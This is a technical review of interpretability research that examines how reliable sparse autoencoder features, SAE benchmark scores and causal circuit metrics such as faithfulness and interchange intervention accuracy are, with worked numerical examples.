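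Matryoshka SAEs change the loss to prevent this. Bussmann and colleagues required the first 2,048 features to rebuild the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536, and added up the errors. If "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" is not, switching off "starts with S" on the word "short" would increase the error of the smallest dictionary. With an average of 40 active features per token, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a plain BatchTopK SAE, and one feature per first letter was enough instead of three. Training took about 50% longer, and the reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%.

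Matryoshka training is only a partial remedy. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still finds redundant features to remove, and *a bunch of matryoshka saes* describes "feature hedging", in which a dictionary that is too small merges concepts that tend to occur together. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tests whether features add up in the way their labels suggest. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow" should add features to the noun and remove none. But in JumpReLU SAEs trained with a Matryoshka loss, adding adjectives switched off some of the noun's features. The dictionary may not be the only cause, since the adjective also changes the model's activation at the noun.

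### Training in 2025 and 2026

The SAEs that Bricken's and Cunningham's groups published in 2023 used ReLU and the L1 penalty, a combination that newer papers include mostly as a baseline. The SAEs that Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025 for all sizes of its Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters, are more typical of current ones. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes them as JumpReLU SAEs with about 16,000 to a million features. The sparsity penalty grows with the squared difference between the number of active features and a target of 10 to 150, so researchers don't have to search for a suitable λ. Another penalty discourages features that are active too often, and training uses a Matryoshka loss. For chat models, McDougall and colleagues started from the base model's SAE and trained it further on the chat model's own replies.

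They also fine-tuned a few SAEs "end to end", adding a loss term that measures how much the model's next-word probabilities change when x̂ replaces x. This penalises errors more when they affect the model's predictions. The added term does not help choose between two exact reconstructions, as in the colour and shape example, because neither changes the probabilities.

The number of tokens used to train SAEs varies widely. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 4 to 16 billion tokens for the SAEs in DeepMind's earlier Gemma 2 collection, but only 50 million for the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs trained for the paper's own comparison. This matters for reproducibility, because SAEs trained for longer learn more similar features.

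### Different seeds, different features

The features an SAE learns depend partly on the random seed that sets its initial weights, so training does not reliably find a single correct dictionary. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with different seeds on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 features, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize overall similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% were shared. Across nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30%.

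Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One had the label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which predicted its activity well, and the other SAE had no similar feature. A single training run therefore misses features that a person would find meaningful.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment with 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The figure is not directly comparable with the 42%, because the model and dictionary size differ and only the decoder directions had to match. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it did so in at most 5%. The type of SAE made a large difference:

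| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

The oldest design, ReLU, is the most reproducible but reconstructs activations worst. Paulo and Belrose also found it more stable than TopK. Longer training improves stability up to a point, but about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

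Removing unstable features damaged next-word prediction less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to make up for their being active less often. Individual unstable features differed between runs, but together they spanned nearly the same subspace each time. A flat plane has many equally good pairs of axes, and runs with different seeds may arrive at different ones. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 80 features in general positions and 20 confined to one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that having many equally good axes can make features unstable, but not that it explains all the instability in real models.

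In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, few features were stable across seeds, but automated descriptions could still score well. A good label is therefore stronger evidence that a model learned a feature when the feature also appears in SAEs trained with different seeds.

### Is there one right dictionary?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about dictionary size in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

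"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find a complete set of features. It uses eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and inserts features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and if it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

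Larger dictionaries fill such gaps, but their features are often not atomic. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. It represented each direction using about four of its own 2,304 features. The "Albert Einstein" feature broke down into parts including scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave out much of each feature. It also has its own sparsity constraint, so the model does not necessarily use the same parts.

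Paulo and Belrose still describe an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, and Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Whether this is enough depends on the purpose. Some researchers had hoped to list every feature in a model and so verify that it will never lie, but they can't do that with a dictionary that misses a different set of features with each seed. A dictionary doesn't have to be complete to explain one behaviour. Two dictionaries can both describe the behaviour correctly, one with a feature for "blue square" and the other with "blue" and "square", as long as interventions on the features have the predicted effects. However, the number of units in a circuit then depends partly on the choice of dictionary. Researchers can check how much by repeating the analysis with another seed, and McDougall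 and colleagues include extra seeds for some of their SAEs.

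## What do feature quality scores measure, and how reliable are they?

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers cannot check a feature dictionary against the right answer and rely on substitute scores instead. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) assembled eight such measures, which have become the standard collection, and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Some of these scores depend on how well the dictionary rebuilds an activation, some on when its features are active, and some on what happens when a researcher changes the features.

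### Reconstruction scores

Variance explained compares the SAE's squared error with the error of always guessing the average activation, x̄:

variance explained = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The score means little without the average number of active features per token, often written L0. Karvonen and colleagues include a dictionary of principal components that rebuilds every activation perfectly, but it needs about as many active features as the activation has dimensions. Even with a low L0, a high score doesn't guarantee that a dictionary explains anything. An infinitely wide dictionary could rebuild everything with one active feature per token by storing a direction for every activation it might encounter.

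For the loss recovered score, the researcher puts the reconstruction back into the model and measures how well the model still predicts the next token. With H for the average prediction loss,

loss recovered = (H_SAE − H_zero) / (H_original − H_zero)

where H_zero is the loss when the activation is set to zero. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 with the activation zeroed, and is 2.4 with the reconstruction. The score is 7.6/8.0, or 0.95. That sounds nearly perfect, but a loss increase of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about a third less probability (e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67). Zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that almost anything looks good beside it.

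### Activation scores

Automated interpretability is the label test from the previous section, in which a judge model predicts which passages activate a feature. In SAEBench, the judge is GPT-4o-mini, which receives 14 passages per feature: the two with the highest activation, two from a sample weighted by activation, and ten random ones. The score is the judge's accuracy. If the feature is inactive on all ten random passages, a judge that always answered "inactive" would score about 0.71, so a score of 0.8 is only about 0.09 above that baseline.

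Sparse probing starts from a concept instead of a feature. The researcher chooses a yes-or-no question, such as whether a biography describes a nurse, and finds the k features whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples. The researcher then trains a classifier on only those features. High accuracy with k = 1 means a single feature is nearly enough to detect the concept. SAEBench uses 35 such questions from five datasets. A later variant, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets and tunes the classifier more carefully.

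### Intervention scores

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) adapts SHIFT, a method for removing an unwanted cue from a classifier by ablating features. The researcher trains a linear classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so that it can use gender as well as profession. Next comes the ablation of the N features most closely tied to gender, and a test on a balanced set of biographies:

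SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_ideal − A_biased)

Here A is accuracy, and the ideal classifier was trained on unbiased data to predict profession. If ablation raises accuracy from 65% to 77% and the ideal classifier's accuracy is 95%, SCR is (77 − 65)/(95 − 65), or 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier per class, for example one for attorneys and one for dentists. Ablating the N features most important to the attorney classifier should lower that classifier's accuracy without affecting the others. The score is the drop in its accuracy minus the average drop in the others.

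RAVEL tests whether editing features can change one attribute of an entity without changing others. The researcher encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies some of Tokyo's feature activations into Paris, decodes the result and runs the model from there. Ideally, the model completes "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan" but still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". A mask trained on 7,000 examples determines which features to copy. The score averages success at changing the chosen attribute and at preserving the others.

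| Score | What it is | Does it change the model's computation? | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | Share of the activations' variance that the dictionary rebuilds | No | Whether the directions match anything the model uses |
| Active features per token | Average count of nonzero features; lower is sparser | No | Not a quality score by itself |
| Loss recovered | Prediction loss with the reconstruction in place, relative to zeroing | Yes, with the whole dictionary at once | Which features preserve the behaviour |
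| Automated interpretability | Accuracy of a judge that predicts activity from a label | No | What the feature does to later layers |
| Sparse probing | Accuracy of a classifier that reads k features | No | Whether the model reads them too |
| SCR | Share of a classifier's bias that ablation removes | No; only the added classifier reads the edited activation | Whether the model's own output would change |
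| TPP | Damage to one classifier minus damage to the others | No, as with SCR | The same, and side effects on concepts outside the test |
| RAVEL | Success at editing one attribute and sparing others | Yes | Whether any single feature carries the attribute |

SCR and TPP intervene on an activation, but the model's later layers never run on the edited version. Loss recovered is a form of activation patching in which x̂ replaces x. Some feature scores are therefore causal, and they overlap with measures that circuit researchers use, such as faithfulness. SAEBench's other two measures are absorption and unlearning. The unlearning measure tests whether suppressing certain features removes knowledge of dangerous biology.

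### Good reconstruction, poor features

Karvonen and colleagues mainly found that better reconstruction does not reliably bring better results on the other measures. The clearest example is Matryoshka SAEs, which did best on five of the eight measures (absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP) with 40 to 200 active features per token, although TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed activations better at the same sparsity. Increasing dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved loss recovered and automated interpretability in every design, but absorption got worse, as did SCR in most designs. These comparisons come from Gemma-2-2B. In the much smaller Pythia-160M, the Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear.

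Artificial data allow a more direct test, because the researcher knows the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generated activations from 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions. Some features could occur only alongside a more general one, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and others tended to occur together. Among SAEs with 4,096 features, the Matryoshka design recovered the true directions best, despite reconstructing the activations poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time to fit whatever remains of the activation, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the directions poorly. When the same directions were packed into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more variance but recovered the directions less well, apparently because they used accidental overlaps between directions to lower their error.

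No SAE design recovered all the features, even though every concept in this data was built to be a linear direction. The best SAEs detected the true features with an F1 score (which is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.88, while classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 0.97.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report a wider gap in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They placed 3,200 feature directions in 100 dimensions and made some features far more common than others. All four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. TopK recovered 43%. The directions overlap more in this test than in SynthSAEBench, so the percentages may understate recovery in real models. The failure on rare features is still a concern, because a dictionary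 could miss most of them and still explain nearly as much variance.

### Testing the tests

The most thorough check of these scores is *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026) by Chanin, who co-authored SAEBench. It tests whether sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretability, SCR, TPP and RAVEL each give repeatable scores, can tell SAEs apart during training, and track the ground truth on synthetic data.

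To measure repeatability, Chanin scored the same SAE five times, changing only the random seed, so any spread in the scores is noise. The SAE has 65,000 features and comes from Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 collection.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation, as % of average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
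| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features ablated | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features ablated | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column applies when a researcher scores two SAEs once each. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s, where s is the standard deviation of one score. Because s is estimated from only five runs, the 95% threshold for the difference is about 2.78 × √2 × s, or 3.93s. For TPP with 50 features, this threshold is almost as large as the score.

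Chanin then trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Two were BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with 50 or 100 active features per token. Most scores rose with training, but TPP and SCR fell for all four SAEs when the tests ablated 50 or more features, and SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at the usual setting of ten. Taken at face value, these declines imply that a barely trained SAE is better than a finished one. Training could make features worse, since it optimises only reconstruction and sparsity, so the decline alone doesn't prove that the scores are wrong.

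Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations from SynthSAEBench and built versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP for them. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones. A correlation of +1 would mean that the score ranks the SAEs correctly.

| Score | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 features | +0.49 to +0.87, depending on the type of question |
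| TPP, 10 features ablated | −0.03 |
| SCR, 10 features ablated | +0.65 |
| SCR, 500 features ablated | −0.64 |

SCR looks acceptable at ten features, but a perfect dictionary built from the true directions scored lower on it than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin advises against using SCR or TPP at all. Dropping them weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since they are two of the five measures that supported it. The remaining support comes from sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption, and from direct evidence on artificial data. The test could not cover automated interpretability or RAVEL, because both need real text and a real language model.

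Different scores should also rank SAEs in a similar order. Across the four very different SAEs, the average rank correlation between pairs of scores was 0.44. Chanin repeated the analysis on four similar Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used, and the average fell to 0.08. The one-feature and ten-feature versions of sparse probing had a correlation of −0.4. Rankings of four items are coarse, and noise alone could bring the average close to zero. Retraining each of the similar SAEs with three seeds suggests that noise is a large part of the problem. The design of the SAE, rather than the seed or the moment of measurement, explained more than a fifth of the variance in only seven of 34 scores. Four of those were basic reconstruction statistics, and the others were RAVEL and two versions of sae-probes. A small gain in a single training run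 is therefore weak evidence that a new design is better, and such comparisons are common in SAE research.

### Scrambled dictionaries and random models

A control can also show which part of a dictionary a score depends on. Chanin took a trained SAE and shuffled its decoder, so that each feature was active on the same text as before but had another feature's direction. Sparse probing went from 0.858 to 0.857, and automated interpretability stayed at 0.790. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29 and SCR from 0.21 to zero. Sparse probing and automated interpretability therefore don't measure a feature's direction, which determines what the feature would do in a circuit. SCR evidently detects a dictionary this badly broken, even though it ranks working ones poorly. When Chanin randomised all the weights instead, automated interpretability was still 0.69, close to the 71% a judge could get by always answering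 "inactive".

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with parts of the dictionary frozen at random values. On sparse probing, a BatchTopK SAE with random, frozen decoder directions scored 0.70, the same as a normally trained one. This fits the shuffling result, because the encoder could still learn when to activate each feature. On RAVEL, frozen directions scored about 0.6, compared with 0.72–0.74 for normal training. A score of 0.6 is surprisingly high for random vectors, but the mask can copy many features at once, so the edit may succeed even if no single feature represents the country.

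In another version, training could move the directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These SAEs came close to normal ones on every measure, with 0.88 against 0.90 on automated interpretability and 0.79 against 0.85 on variance explained. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. However, the constraint still leaves considerable room for learning. A direction of length 1 with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular component of length 0.6, which training can orient freely. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are almost at right angles, so a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature is far above chance. The versions with fully fixed directions are a better control because they don't allow this learning, and they explained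 only about 60% of the variance.

Randomising the language model itself tests whether a good score shows that the model learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while in the smallest models the trained version scored more clearly above the random one. Scores dropped to near chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

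The labels for random models may be correct, because a random network still carries information about which token it received, and a feature that is active on only one word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later features were more abstract, while features of random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Loss recovered is uninformative for random models because they predict text badly with or without the SAE.

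Some other scores separate trained models from random ones better. When Karvonen and colleagues compared a trained and a random Pythia-1B, the trained model's SAEs did much better on sparse probing and SCR but only slightly better on automated interpretability. TPP was higher for the random model. They attributed this to random activations producing weaker classifiers, which makes the scores hard to compare across models.

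### What an average over features can hide

Most dictionary scores count every feature equally, or use a random sample, but a few features are far more active than the rest. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total feature activation:

dominance of feature i = f_i / (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, accounted for 7.8% of total activation. If these ten are hard to interpret, they will barely lower the average score over the whole dictionary.

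Zhang and Wang also object to asking a judge only whether a feature is active. If a feature responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but its label mentions only Socrates, a judge shown passages containing neither will predict "inactive" every time, and the label will get a perfect score. In their own test, the judge must instead rank three passages with low, medium and high activation, which a random guess would get right one time in six. On all 80 artificial features, this test scored a correct label above one with medium and high activation reversed, while yes-or-no scoring did so on at most 22.

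Across more than 600 SAEs, judges ordered the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. This small gap was not significant for JumpReLU or Gated SAEs, but it was about six points for BatchTopK. The two groups differed more in redundancy, with the most dominant quarter having 1.64 times its proportional share of near-duplicates (pairs of features whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7). Dominance measures only how active a feature is, and a very active feature can have little effect on the output. The most dominant features therefore may not be the ones that contribute most to the model's computation, although Zhang and Wang describe them that way.

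Zhang and Wang tested the effects of one pair of near-duplicate features in an SAE for Pythia-160M. One feature is active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "their" and "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only seven times together, and each has an accurate label. Zhang and Wang then added each feature's direction to the model's activations where neither feature was active. Both additions raised the logit of the target word "aim" by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61), and their effects on the output had a cosine similarity of 0.94. A researcher who had only the labels would take the features for two different grammatical signals.

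## What do causal scores measure, and when do they mislead?

To show that a circuit produces a behaviour, researchers need evidence that the circuit is enough to produce it and that the rest of the model is not. Faithfulness and completeness scores provide this evidence, but they don't test what the circuit's units represent. Researchers use interchange intervention accuracy to test that. All three scores come from interventions on the running model, so they depend on how the researcher intervenes.

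### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let m(C) be the average output measure, such as the logit difference, when everything outside the circuit C is ablated. Let m(M) be its value for the intact model and m(∅) its value with every unit ablated. Arora and colleagues, following earlier work on circuits, define

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

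where M∖C is the circuit's complement, meaning all the units outside it. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated, 3.3 with the circuit alone and 0.85 with the complement alone. Then

faithfulness = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8

completeness = (0.85 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.1

The name "completeness" is confusing, because a perfect circuit scores 0. The score is useful when a model has two groups of units that can each do the whole task. A circuit containing only one group would have a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness would also be 1, which shows that the circuit leaves out other units that can do the task. Neither score has to lie between 0 and 1. A circuit can have a faithfulness above 1 if it omits units that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit.

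The full model scores perfectly on both measures, so they are informative only for circuits much smaller than the model. Researchers therefore add a third criterion, minimality, which requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary units or edges.

### How the ablation changes the score

The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit is m(C)/m(M), without the baseline. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept this definition and varied the rest of the procedure. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. When they ablated edges only at the token positions that the circuit leaves out, which best matches what Wang's group had proposed, the median was well above 100%. Scores were lower when they ablated with counterfactual values instead of averages, and when they ablated at every position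 instead of only those the circuit leaves out. Using more sentences to compute the averages raised the score. Miller and colleagues also compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found no two the same.

The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang's group averaged first. A good average can hide large errors in both directions, and the circuit's scores on individual prompts varied widely. A few were in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero.

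Some of these differences arise because different ablations test different tasks. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what proportion of the tokens so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation deletes this information and breaks the program, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but counterfactual ablation replaces the information with an identical copy, so the edge looks unnecessary. The ACDC search algorithm seemed to do poorly with counterfactual values on compiled models because the reference circuits assumed zero ablation. Once Miller and colleagues corrected the reference circuits for counterfactual ablation, ACDC and two other search methods recovered them perfectly.

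Later work finds the same sensitivity in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses counterfactual ablation to find circuits that complete Python documentation. Under mean ablation, two of these circuits, one in Gemma-3-1B and one in Llama-3.2-3B, fell to zero accuracy, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), zero ablation made a comparison set of heads labelled "near-zero" look more faithful than the circuit in several languages, although removing that set did much less damage than removing the circuit. One possible reason is that zeroing the other heads also removed some that interfered with the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments with both zero and mean ablation, which is a simple way to check whether a conclusion depends on the ablation method.

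### Why effects don't add up

It is tempting to read a list of indirect effects as shares of a total. Suppose two heads, a and b, each have the value 1 normally and 0 when ablated, and the logit difference is 4 in the intact model. The effects of ablation depend on how later layers combine the heads:

| Logit difference | Ablate a | Ablate b | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + 2b | −2 | −2 | −4 |
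| 4 × the larger of a and b | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 4 × a × b | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The separate effects add up to the joint effect only in the first row. In the second row, either head is enough, so testing them one at a time would miss both. In the third row, the model needs both heads, and the separate effects add up to twice the joint effect.

*Circuit Condensation* describes a method that trains a model further so that fewer edges carry a behaviour. In the resulting IOI circuits, cutting all the edges lowered the median accuracy to 0.52, while cutting an equal number of random edges left it at 0.98. But only 15% of the circuit's edges mattered when cut individually, and in models without the extra training the median share was 0%.

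Ablation can also understate a unit's effect because other units may compensate for its loss. Suppose a head adds 3.0 to the logit difference, and a later head that is normally inactive adds 2.5 once the first head is ablated. The measured effect is only −0.5, but freezing the later head at its original value would reveal the full −3.0. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small compensate in this way. Ablating a whole circuit can also activate backup units outside it, which makes the circuit look incomplete even if those units do little in the intact model.

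### Testing what a unit represents

To test what a circuit's units compute, a researcher first writes the hypothesis as a small algorithm with named variables. For subject-verb agreement, the algorithm could be "find the subject's number, then choose the matching verb", with number as the only intermediate variable. In an interchange intervention, the researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm and in the model. Setting the number variable for "The parents" to its value for "The teacher" makes the algorithm output "is". In the model, the researcher copies the activations thought to encode number from the run on "The teacher" into the run on "The parents", then checks whether "is" now has a higher logit than "are". Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs on which the model's output after the swap matches the algorithm's.

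A high IIA can be less impressive than it looks. If the subjects in half the pairs have the same grammatical number, the algorithm predicts no change for those pairs, so a swap that does nothing would already have an IIA of about 50%.

The theory behind this test is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on the algorithm's variables has the same effects as intervening on the matching parts of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses this theory as a common language for many interpretability methods, including activation patching, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders.

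The part that holds a variable need not be a whole head or a single neuron. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns which directions to swap. For a single direction v of length 1, the swap changes an activation h to

h′ = h + (v·h_source − v·h) v

where h_source is the activation on the other input. This replaces the component along v and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Gradient descent adjusts v until the model's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. For a variable that needs several dimensions, DAS learns a rotation of the whole activation and swaps some of the rotated coordinates. A later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), called Boundless DAS, also learns how many to swap.

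DAS needs a hypothesis in advance, unlike dictionary learning, and it optimises a direction's effect on the output, whereas dictionary learning optimises reconstruction. Even a perfect DAS result can leave more to explain. In the original study, a network's representation of whether one word entails another matched the hypothesis perfectly, but it broke down further into representations of the individual words.

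### The subspace illusion

Because DAS searches for any direction that changes the output as predicted, it may find one that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, construct a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output:

hidden units: (x, 0, x)

output: 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third unit carries the signal from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is causally disconnected. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero.

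An input of 1 gives hidden units (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. But DAS could instead propose the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two activations differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, as if the patch had changed x. The difference along this direction comes entirely from the disconnected unit, and the effect on the output comes entirely from the dormant one, though neither unit affects the output in a normal run.

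Large models can contain many such directions. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small projects 3,072 neurons down to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the direction that encodes which name comes first in IOI sentences, in the MLP neurons of layer 8 and, separately, in the residual stream after that layer. The table gives the percentage by which each patch lowered the logit difference. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

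| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual stream has no single disconnected part, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the three name movers don't read. The residual-stream direction remains effective in every row. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so finding an effective direction doesn't show that the layer learned anything relevant.

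Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute the word "illusion". They argue that such directions are facts about how networks represent information, and that the check for disconnected parts would also reject good directions. In the toy network, removing the disconnected part of the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But the output drops only because the vector's length has shrunk to about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1, which a swap along a direction requires, restores the output to 5. The same happens with the supposedly illusory direction, so the check doesn't distinguish between them in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden layer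 swaps the directions' roles. In a real model, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can halve the logit difference without changing any answers, for instance by lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a 50% shift from one of them is significant. In their factual recall experiments, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues reasonably object that the direction could memorise the answer. That objection doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, which tested the direction on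 new names and sentence templates.

The two groups' measurements agree closely. Wu and colleagues got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Whatever researchers call the MLP direction, comparing it with a patch of the whole layer keeps them from wrongly concluding that the layer normally carries the signal.

Their results also show why testing heads individually can fail. No single head in layer 8 had an IIA above roughly 0% for name position. The two most important heads together scored below 20%, and all the heads in the layer were needed to reach the full score.

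### Flexible maps can fit almost any hypothesis

DAS allows only rotations of the activation, but causal abstraction has no such restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, almost any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the same task. The proof mainly assumes that every input produces a different activation in each layer, and that each layer has activations that lead to every possible output. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore identify the inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and select an activation that produces that output.

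Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained invertible neural networks as maps for Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their hypothesis for the IOI task had one variable, the order of the names. Only the two largest models learned the task, but the maps reached 100% IIA on models of every size when their weights were random. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training. With linear maps, IIA followed the model's ability much more closely, though it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy.

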